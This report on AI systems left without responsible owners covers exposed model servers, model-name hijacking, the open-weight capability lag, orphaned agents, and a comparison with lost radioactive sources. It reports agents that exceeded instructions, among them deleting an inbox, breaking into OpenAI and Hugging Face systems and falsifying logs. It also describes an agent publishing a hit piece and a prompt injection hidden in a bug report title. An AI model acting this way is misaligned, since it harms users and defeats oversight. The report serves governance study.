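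SentinelLABS could not identify the network type for 16% to 19% of the hosts, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The owner of a host on an unclassified network may still be traceable through the network's operator, and knowing that a host is on a home connection doesn't reveal whose home it is. About a third of the hosts were with very large cloud companies, which could disconnect them. Perhaps only the internet provider has similar power over a computer in someone's home.

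More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to search files or run code. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when a server has no password. In Ollama, however, the label means only that the model can write these requests. A separate program has to carry them out, and the scan does not show how many of the models had access to private files or live accounts.

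Most of the exposed models were also fairly small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the best models of the time. A stranger could use them to write spam at the owner's expense, which is a nuisance but much less worrying than open access to a model that can break into computer networks.

### Names that outlive their owners

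Programs often fetch a model automatically from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, using the publisher's name followed by the model's name. If the publisher deletes its account, a stranger can register the same name and upload something else under the same address.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested this for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues whose publishers had deleted their accounts, then registered some of the abandoned names. Under those names, they uploaded replacement models containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed these models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the environments where the models ran. Google's environment was an isolated container with limited reach. The researchers removed the hidden code afterwards.

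A transfer is harder to spot than a deletion, which at least causes an error that somebody might notice. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, and everything seems to work. If the old account then disappears and a stranger takes its name, the redirect breaks and programs start fetching the stranger's model without any interruption.

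Saraf and Balassiano searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They showed in tests that the attack works, but they report no case of a criminal using it. The number of projects is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since many of the projects on GitHub have hardly any users.

This problem has a simple technical fix. A program can request one exact version of a model, identified by a code computed from its files. A replacement won't match, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Users can also keep their own verified copy. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have gone, and blocks those models from being deployed.

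### How soon do the strongest abilities become downloadable?

The models on exposed home computers were weak partly because the best models are closed. The developers of the strongest models can restrict what those models do until open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the same index to the day an open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

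The lag at release matters more for control, because nobody could withdraw Kimi's level of ability after 4 November. The 93-day figure will grow by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears.

Other groups find longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. AISI tested hacking ability, as did Epoch AI's Alexander Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

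| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of model and test. Kimi K3, released in July, was 95 days behind by Raschka's general measure. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

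It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have caught up somewhat. By Raschka's measure, though, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind laboratories' internal models is probably longer.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. Those organisations used the head start to find and fix flaws. Within about five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that also builds working attacks on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass.

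Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests a somewhat weaker model. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so that lag would put it level with closed models from about February or March, shortly before Mythos Preview. Either way, Anthropic still controls its own model, but its restrictions can't stop another company from releasing a model with similar abilities.

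Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic quoted in the article replies that criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

Hardware limits delay the spread of the most capable models to ordinary devices. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on one general index, while the best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. If this pattern holds, home computers will be able to run models as good as today's data-centre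 models by the end of 2027. Kembery (2024) had warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that rules built around huge data centres would miss small models.

### Old devices that still go online

Connected devices without AI already show what can happen after support ends. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were infecting old internet routers that no longer received security updates. The routers still worked, so their owners had little reason to replace them. The criminals sold access to the routers, which made buyers' traffic seem to come from ordinary households. American prosecutors charged four men and said the business had earned more than $46 million.

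An old device with a local model could have the same weakness, and open-weight models may make such devices easier to attack. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. Firefox users are safe from that attack once they install the update, but a device that no longer gets updates stays vulnerable. If it shares software with newer products, any fix for those products could reveal a flaw in the old device.

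Authorities can sometimes step in when the maker doesn't. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI got court permission to delete malicious software remotely from hundreds of American routers, most of them too old for updates. The protection the FBI added lasted only until a router restarted, so it advised owners to replace the devices.

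## What happens to AI agents that nobody is responsible for?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools and accounts to carry out a task, often on a schedule and without step-by-step instructions. For example, an agent might read a company mailbox every morning and enter the invoices into the bookkeeping system. It needs permission to open files, send messages or change records, and that permission can remain valid after the person who gave it is gone. An agent is orphaned if it still runs, or still has valid access, but no identifiable person is responsible for it.

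### How an agent loses its owner

Usually, an employee sets up an agent as part of ordinary office work and connects it to the systems it needs. For some systems, the employee logs in and approves the connection, which creates an access token that belongs to the employee's account. For others, the employee pastes in an API key, a long password that one program sends to another. The employee then sets a schedule or a webhook, a web address that starts the agent whenever another program sends it a message. After that, the agent can run without anyone opening it.

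When an employee leaves, the personnel system sends the company's other software an instruction to close the employee's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes SCIM, the standard that automates this for people. An extension that would register agents in the same way, each with its own owner, was still an experimental draft in 2025. Without something like it, what happens to an agent after the employee leaves depends on the type of credential it uses.

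An agent that relies on an employee's account will probably break after the employee leaves. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that automated workflows can fail if their connections belong to someone who has left. Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die* says that adding a co-owner doesn't necessarily help, because each step still runs under the connection the original maker authorised.

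If an agent uses an API key, closing the account may not stop it, because the key is still valid. *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break* (Dodds, 2026) describes workflows that leave with the engineer and others that keep running on the engineer's keys. *AI Identity* (2026) cites figures suggesting that keys are the more common arrangement, with about 46% of organisations running their agents on shared API keys and only 22% giving agents their own identities. Cancelling a shared key is awkward because every other program that uses it stops working too.

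The logs may not help anyone find the agent either. Many systems record an agent's action as if the user had done it, so an administrator could find a former employee's name on a change made last week. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also argues that the company should delete the agent's identity from every connected system, not just cancel its current credentials.

Staff departures are only one way AI agents become orphaned. FSI-AgentGov's *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, a governance framework for Microsoft's agent tools, also includes agents that never had an assigned owner, agents whose software environment has been deleted, and inactive agents. In 2025, Microsoft added controls for finding, blocking and deleting agents whose creators had left, according to its *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025). Microsoft's newer identity system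 passes responsibility to the departed person's manager, according to *Manage agent identities in your organization*.

### Running, idle or just unapproved

Discussions of "shadow" or "forgotten" agents tend to mix three situations with different risks:

| Situation | Who is responsible? | Can it act? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned and running | Nobody | Yes, on schedule | Mistakes go unseen |
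| Orphaned and idle | Nobody | Only if something triggers it | Someone else uses its access |
| Unapproved, with an owner | The employee who made it | Yes | Nobody has reviewed its security |

An unapproved agent can be quite safe if its owner is careful, and the owner can switch it off quickly. It becomes an orphan when the owner leaves, and the company is unlikely to look for it because the company never knew the agent existed.

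### An invented example

Suppose an accounts clerk at a furniture wholesaler sets up an agent to read the shared invoice mailbox at seven each morning and update the supplier records. The agent uses the mailbox password and an API key for the accounting software, and its €30 monthly platform fee is charged to the company card. The clerk tells it to message her about anything unusual and to go ahead if she hasn't objected within two days, so that her holidays don't delay payments.

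She leaves in March, and the IT department closes her account that evening. The next morning the agent runs as usual. Her colleagues see the invoices appear and assume the accounting software is producing them.

In September, a fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details. The agent sends a query to the clerk's closed account, receives no objection and updates the record two days later. The company pays €48,000 to the fraudster and finds out in October, when the real supplier asks for its money. The agent followed the clerk's instructions, but they only made sense while she was there to read its messages.

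Several things could have stopped the agent before September:

- **An unpaid bill.** If the clerk had used her own card, the platform would have suspended the agent soon after she cancelled it.
- **An expired token.** A key valid for 90 days would have run out by June.
- **A retired model.** Requests fail once the provider withdraws the model, unless the platform switches to a newer one automatically.
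- **A changed interface.** A new login page or a renamed field can break the connection, though an agent may find a way round a change that would defeat a simple script.

Only the key's expiry ends access. In the other three cases, the agent stops working, but anyone who finds its credentials may still be able to use them.

A simple calculation shows why most orphaned agents probably don't run for very long. Give each of these events an invented 30% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. If n of them can affect an agent, the chance that it is still running after t years is

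0.7^(n × t)

An agent that can be stopped by an unpaid platform bill, a retired model, an expired key or a changed interface has a 24% chance of still running after one year and a 6% chance after two. An agent that uses a model on the office's own computer has no platform bill and no provider to retire the model. If its key also never expires, only a changed interface can stop it, and the chance that it is still running rises to 70% after one year and 49% after two.

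### What the surveys measured

The most alarming figure is in the title of a Cloud Security Alliance press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). It comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Of the respondents, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and half of those said it had happened more than once. This is weaker than the title's claim because security staff know about an agent once they have found it, although a company that has found one may well have others. An agent that the security team didn't know about may also still have an owner. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and on language-model platforms, where the employee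 who built one may still be using it.

The survey's figures on retirement are more relevant. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Token Security (2026) reports on its own blog that 52% had a process for creating them. Respondents can probably say fairly reliably whether a procedure exists. But a careful administrator can delete old agents without one, so some of the 79% without a formal process may have no orphaned agents.

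In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for a different sponsor, put the share at nearly half. With 418 respondents, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the difference probably comes more from who answered and how the question defined an incident.

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Arrakis, which examined activity logs for thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

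The 60-day figure probably overstates abandonment. An agent that prepares a quarterly report goes about 91 days between runs, so on any given day there is a one-in-three chance it last ran more than 60 days ago. The 180-day figure avoids this problem except for yearly tasks.

About a quarter of the dormant agents had a webhook that would accept requests from outside the company without checking who sent them. If "dormant" means 60 days without a run, that is 19% of all enabled agents. Separately, 19% of agents used keys that never expired. A stranger could use an idle agent of this sort to get into systems that its creator connected years ago.

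Arrakis also sells security software, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. The logs don't show who was responsible for each agent. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, explains the inactivity by saying that in most companies nobody owns an agent once it falls out of use, but the figures don't test that explanation.

A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is more reassuring. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports that 59% of the survey's 1,100 respondents used agents in May 2026, but 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot. Evidently, somebody watches most of these agents while they are in use. There seems to be no independent count of agents whose owners have gone.

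### Two weeks with six persistent agents

Some of the best evidence on how persistent agents fail comes from *Agents of Chaos*, which reports a February 2026 experiment by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and a scheduler. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with email and command-line access. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

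The researchers designed the experiment to find out which failures are possible, so it can't show how common they are. They also gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default and ignored its advice to keep untrusted people out of the chat. Every agent had an owner, so the results apply to orphaned agents only by inference.

Some of the failures would clearly be worse if the agent had no owner. A researcher asked one agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and check that it didn't go stale. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent said such programs would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two running. A company could therefore find and delete an old agent and still miss the programs the agent had started.

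Another researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel he and the agent had already been using, the agent checked his permanent user ID and refused his requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. The owner was around to repair the damage, but if the owner had left the company, a stranger might have kept control.

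A third case shows what an owner can do. A researcher used guilt to push an agent into one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. After more than an hour, the owner ended the exchange with a single message.

But the experiment also gives reasons to doubt that an abandoned agent would do much. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked for instructions, even when told to act on their own. Their scheduled jobs often failed until an OpenClaw update on 10 February, and people had to notice and restart them. Two agents that the researchers had told to keep answering each other stopped by themselves after about an hour. Agents like these might have stalled if left alone, though newer models may need less help.

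### Harm outside the laboratory

The best-documented harms from persistent agents involve agents that still had an owner. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She was able to stop it because she was watching and knew which machine it was on.

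The AI agent MJ Rathbun had an owner whom nobody else could identify. It submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code. A blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness then appeared under the agent's name. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

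The operator came forward after six days, still anonymously. They said they had told the agent to manage its own schedule and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having directed it and 5% to a human posing as an AI. The operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

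One person could switch MJ Rathbun off throughout, so it was not an orphan. But for those six days Shambaugh had nobody to ask, much as if the agent had been orphaned. The operator had also switched between several model providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

Thousands of other OpenClaw agents were installed on people's computers without their consent. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and used it to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw with full access to the system. Krebs on Security reports the installations but no damage by the agents themselves.

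A large, capable owner does not guarantee safety either. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The paper argues that control requires a person who can detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. An orphaned agent has no such person by definition, but OpenAI's agents also continued for weeks, even though the people overseeing them had the power to stop them.

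Serious harm from an orphaned agent is therefore plausible, but no pattern of it has been documented. Strangers have taken over agents, agents have deleted things they shouldn't have, and idle agents keep credentials that still work. Such failures probably last longer when nobody is watching, but there is little direct evidence of how often that happens.

### Agents that hold their own money

Unpaid bills are less likely to stop an agent that pays for itself. Some agents hold funds on a blockchain, a record shared by thousands of computers. Programs stored on a blockchain are very hard to remove, even for their authors. In 2016, stopping one such program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the whole network.

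*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose language-model agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. Sealed hardware can hold an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. If that person dies or loses access, the agent can keep trading.

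How long it lasts depends on its balance:

days left = balance ÷ (daily costs − daily income)

An agent with $5,000 that spends $20 a day and earns $10 would last 500 days. If it earns at least as much as it spends, the money never runs out. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it by paying into its wallet.

Such an agent's model still has to run on physical computers, whose operators can switch them off or refuse the work. An agent with enough money might move to another host, but it would still need one. Hu and Fangting's claim that nobody can shut the agent down is therefore truer of its wallet than of the agent as a whole. They list model providers, hardware makers and computing networks among the parties an agent relies on, and they note that companies issuing stablecoins, digital money tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze the agent's funds.

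Designers of AI agents have not settled how to retire them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes an economy of autonomous agents, lists a retirement protocol for dormant agents as future work.

The *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is design fiction. It centres on an invented technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the agent passes to the heir. If the heir doesn't claim it, the community votes for a new steward, and if none is chosen, the agent becomes common property.

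Hu and Fangting then attacked their own rule in a role-playing exercise with language models. The attackers began by forging death certificates to steal agents from living owners. By the end, an agent had hired people to pass identity checks for it and invented a human heir through whom it inherited itself. The exercise exposed a practical weakness in the rule, because a register can show that every agent has an owner even when some of the owners don't exist.

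## How far does the comparison between radioactive sources and AI hold?

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they usually mean bombs, treaties or power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in the nuclear past. These works cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Those on domestic rules look mainly at nuclear power and other risky industries such as aviation.

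Hatz's review doesn't mention radioactive sources. Hatz searched for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", which might have missed a paper about hospital or industrial sources. The nearest thing to such a paper may be one sentence in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, where Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) survey what "loss of control" means in different industries. They note that in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or the loss of a licensed source. They don't pursue the comparison, because the meanings vary too much to help with AI and because no other industry has had to deal with an agent that drives the loss itself.

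Nobody appears to have tested the comparison with sources, so any lesson from it is an inference.

### Why sources may be a closer match than weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

Critics have good objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no scarce ingredient like plutonium. It also argues that AI's value comes in degrees, whereas owning even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that a clear technical line separates civilian from military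 nuclear work, but no similar line separates harmless from harmful AI.

Most of these objections are much weaker against a comparison with civilian sources:

| | Nuclear weapons | Civilian sources | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | A few governments | Hospitals, factories, universities, small firms | Companies, governments, households |
| Line between peaceful and harmful | Fairly clear | None: the same cobalt treats and injures | None: the same model helps and harms |
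| Danger | Extreme even for one | Graded, from Category 5 to Category 1 | Graded, by ability and access |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Material from reactors | Advanced chips for training, none for copying |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) makes a related objection to nuclear comparisons in general, arguing that AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology because it is much easier to obtain.

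### One object or many copies

When a recovery team puts a radioactive source in a lead container, nobody else has that source, but a model's weights may be on thousands of computers, so deleting one copy changes little. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report, warns that altered versions of an open model can also spread and do harm without the developer's knowledge.

Copying also makes theft harder to notice. The contractor in Perth could see that the capsule was missing from its gauge, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That helps a laboratory guard its servers, but it doesn't help once the weights have been published.

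Supporters of nuclear-style controls reply that AI still depends on physical resources. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a trained model is intangible but points out that developing one takes very expensive equipment and energy. A government could track these to monitor who builds new models, but this would be little help with abandonment, which usually begins after training has finished.

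Copying therefore makes abandoned models much harder to manage, and source recovery programmes offer little guidance. Hatz would still consider it useful to learn that a nuclear policy won't transfer. The European rule that a buyer must arrange for a source's removal before receiving it does carry over, because a developer has the most control over a model just before releasing it.

Recovering an agent's access is easier than recovering a model. If ten people have copied an agent's API key, the company that issued the key can shut out all ten by cancelling it.

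### No half-life to look up

A keeper can calculate when a caesium source will fall below its D-value, but software has no such date. An abandoned agent may stop working within months because a login page has changed, or it may become riskier as people discover flaws that nobody fixes.

The invented numbers for orphaned agents can illustrate both effects. Suppose again that each thing that could stop an agent has a 30% chance of doing so in any year. Suppose also that people discover a serious flaw in its software every two years on average, and nobody repairs it. If n things could stop the agent, the chance that it is still running after t years with at least one known flaw is

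0.7^(n × t) × (1 − e^(−t/2))

| Years after abandonment | Caesium activity left | Agent running with a known flaw, if one thing could stop it | The same, if four things could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 19% | 11% |
| 1 | 98% | 28% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 31% | 4% |
| 5 | 89% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 79% | 3% | Almost zero |

The risk from the agent rises and then falls. It peaks after about 21 months if only one thing could stop the agent, and after about seven months if four could. On these numbers, an abandoned agent is easier to manage than abandoned caesium because most of the danger passes within a few years. But a company that looks for orphaned agents once a year could miss the period of highest risk. The calculation also leaves out idle credentials, which may stay usable long after the agent has stopped.

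Collecting disused devices promptly matters for AI as well as for radioactive sources. Ranking by danger is harder to apply to AI. A source's activity can only fall, so an old ranking errs on the safe side, but an AI system's ranking could become too low as soon as someone finds a new flaw in the system or builds a better hacking tool.

### Somebody pays for the electricity

A running AI system needs electricity, a computer and often paid accounts, whereas a radioactive source in a basement needs no power or internet connection and nobody gets a bill for it. An abandoned AI system is therefore easier to manage, because payment records may reveal it and stopping the payments will often stop it.

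But the bill may become too small to notice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that AI hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. If the invented invoice agent's €30 monthly fee fell at that rate, it would be about €5 after five years.

Cutting off payment is also a poor way to retire a system that people depend on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) says that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Switching off a forgotten program at a water company might interrupt people's work, whereas removing a disused source from a storeroom does not. The lighthouse programmes are a better guide here, since Norway and the United States supplied replacement power for many of the generators they removed.

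### Nothing for a detector to pick up

Radiation makes it possible to find a source from the air. *Towards Monte Carlo based Full Spectrum Modeling of Airborne Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Systems* (2024) describes the search for two cobalt-57 sources in an American test missile that strayed into Mexico. An airborne detector helped searchers find them within two days in a 60-square-kilometre area. Their combined activity was about 0.035 TBq, less than twice that of the Australian capsule.

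A model stored on a disk gives off no signal comparable to radiation. Large-scale AI work does leave traces, such as heavy power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has used these traces to identify training runs with 95% accuracy, but in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide, and it can't detect a dormant model, which uses no computing power.

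In the Juárez and Cikande cases, radiation detectors in another country revealed a problem that nobody had reported in the country where it began. No comparable detectors exist for dormant AI, which makes abandonment harder to manage and good records more important. However, searching within a single organisation can be easier, because an administrator can usually list all the accounts and keys that a system has issued. The helicopter team in Georgia could search only a small part of the country.

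### Software can have an expiry date

AI's biggest advantage over radioactive sources is probably that a software maker can send out fixes and can design a program to stop unless somebody renews it. Nobody can repair a capsule remotely or make caesium decay by a chosen date. Gomes describes licences that hardware can check without an internet connection, so that the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

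The expiry date has to be in the chip or the program that runs the model, and anyone who has the weights can switch to a different program. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Existing chips would keep working without them.

Updates also carry risks, as the attack on Cline showed, and they stop if the maker closes. The main lesson from radioactive sources is that safeguards are easier to build in before a technology is deployed. The designers of the Soviet lighthouse generators could have made the casings harder to open, but they could do much less once a thousand generators stood along the coast.

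### An agent can act, and strangers can use it

Stix and colleagues distinguish between stopping an AI system from doing anything more and interrupting the harm it has already started. In Goiânia, the team encased the remnants of the source in concrete, which kept them from causing further harm, though cleaning up the rest of the caesium took far longer. An AI agent can keep changing records while people are still trying to find where it is running.

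Taking over an agent is also safer than stealing a source. A thief has to go to the source and may be badly hurt by it, but a stranger can hijack an agent from another country. People who handled the sources in Goiânia and Lia fell ill, which eventually exposed the danger. Misusing an agent doesn't make the person doing it ill, so the misuse may last longer.

The ability to act mostly makes abandonment harder to manage, but it also means that an agent, unlike a capsule, can check whether its owner still answers and stop if nobody does. The IAEA's idea after Goiânia of treating a missing postcard as a warning would work well here. The invented invoice agent had the opposite instruction, to carry on if the clerk didn't object.

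### Few known victims

Orphaned sources have killed dozens of people, but nobody has documented a pattern of serious harm from abandoned AI. The programmer who blogs as antirez considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents supports that view, since a large company was responsible for the agents throughout.

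One reply is that few people are looking. In *AI Debris*, a paper on harm that outlasts withdrawn AI systems, Frimpong (2026) notes that sectoral regulators don't track when systems are retired. Amazon, for example, dropped a hiring tool that had learned to penalise applications containing the word "women's", but no verified public account shows whether the tool continued to influence recruiters.

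Studies of "abandoned" AI can also miss orphans. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) searched an incident database for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal", then excluded cases in which nobody had decided to stop developing the system. An agent that is still running because nobody made a decision about it would not be in that sample.

Frimpong's better-documented example is a Dutch algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. It stopped using the algorithm in 2019, but by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm outlasted the software, but a known authority was responsible for the algorithm throughout, so the case is weak evidence about systems without an owner.

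Poor records don't prove hidden harm, but a study could test for it. If investigators followed 1,000 orphaned agents for a year and found no serious harm, the yearly risk per agent would probably be below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5% (0.997^1,000). Until someone does such a study, the lack of known victims is a good argument against expensive rules, but not against counting orphaned agents.

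### The fear of nuclear-style restriction

Critics also worry about what a nuclear comparison might justify. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that truly enforcing non-proliferation for AI would mean restricting open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

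Restrictions on AI can also lead people to use it secretly. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Unlike non-proliferation rules, the rules for civilian sources are meant to let tens of thousands of hospitals and firms use dangerous material as long as somebody remains responsible for it. The critics still have a point, because the American rule on germanium-68 kept a promising cancer scan from patients, and requiring a licence for every downloaded model would be the kind of restriction they fear. The comparison supports duties for people who run agents with access to other people's money or data more strongly than it supports limits on who may have a copy of a model.

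### Resilience or records?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which depends on a single chokepoint. Their main example is cybersecurity, where free tools have for years found flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them well.

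A resilient company can limit the damage from an agent it doesn't know about. In the hypothetical invoice fraud, calling the supplier before paying into a new account would have saved the €48,000, whether a clerk, an agent or a hacker had changed the bank details. Radiation detectors at scrapyards can likewise catch a source no matter who lost it.

But detectors miss some shielded sources, and after an alarm someone still has to trace the material, which is much easier if the owner has reported a loss. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some tracking. They propose early-warning systems and tracking access to materials that someone could use in a biological attack.

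How much tracking helps depends on what was abandoned. Nobody can keep a complete list of downloaded models, so protecting against their misuse has to depend mainly on resilience. A company can list its own agents much more easily, and it has good reason to, because the phone call to the supplier would have stopped the fraud but left the agent running with a mailbox password that still worked.

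## Which controls could keep AI systems from being abandoned unsafely?

The hypothetical invoice agent kept running because nobody at the company was required to take it over and nothing made it stop. A company can fix both problems with a few rules for its own agents. Such rules don't help the owner of a camera whose maker has gone out of business, and no rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

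Nobody appears to have tested controls against abandonment on real AI systems, so these ratings are judgements based on how each kind of system works:

| Control | Hosted agent | Connected device | Open-weight model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and successor | Works well | Works while the maker exists | Covers one copy at a time | Minutes per system |
| Register of higher-risk systems | Works well | Can list products, not every home | Can list releases, not copies | Keeping it current |
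| Permissions that lapse | Works well | Suits remote access, not basic functions | Users can remove the limit | Renewals, interrupted work |
| Funded end-of-life plan | Needs little money | Most useful here | Pays for fixes, not a recall | Deposit or premium |
| Emergency custodian | Rarely needed | Works if it can send updates | Has nothing to take over | Staff and secure storage |
| Scanning for ownerless systems | Works inside one organisation | Finds only devices that answer | Misses offline copies | Checking false alarms |
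| Checks before release | Useful | Useful | Last point of control | Testing and delay |

### An owner, a purpose and an expiry date

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent stores its instructions but not the reason for them. They want a named person to own each agent and state its purpose in one line. The agent would have only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited powers that the giver can take back. A separate system would keep the agent's activity log, because OpenAI's test agents falsified their own logs in 2026.

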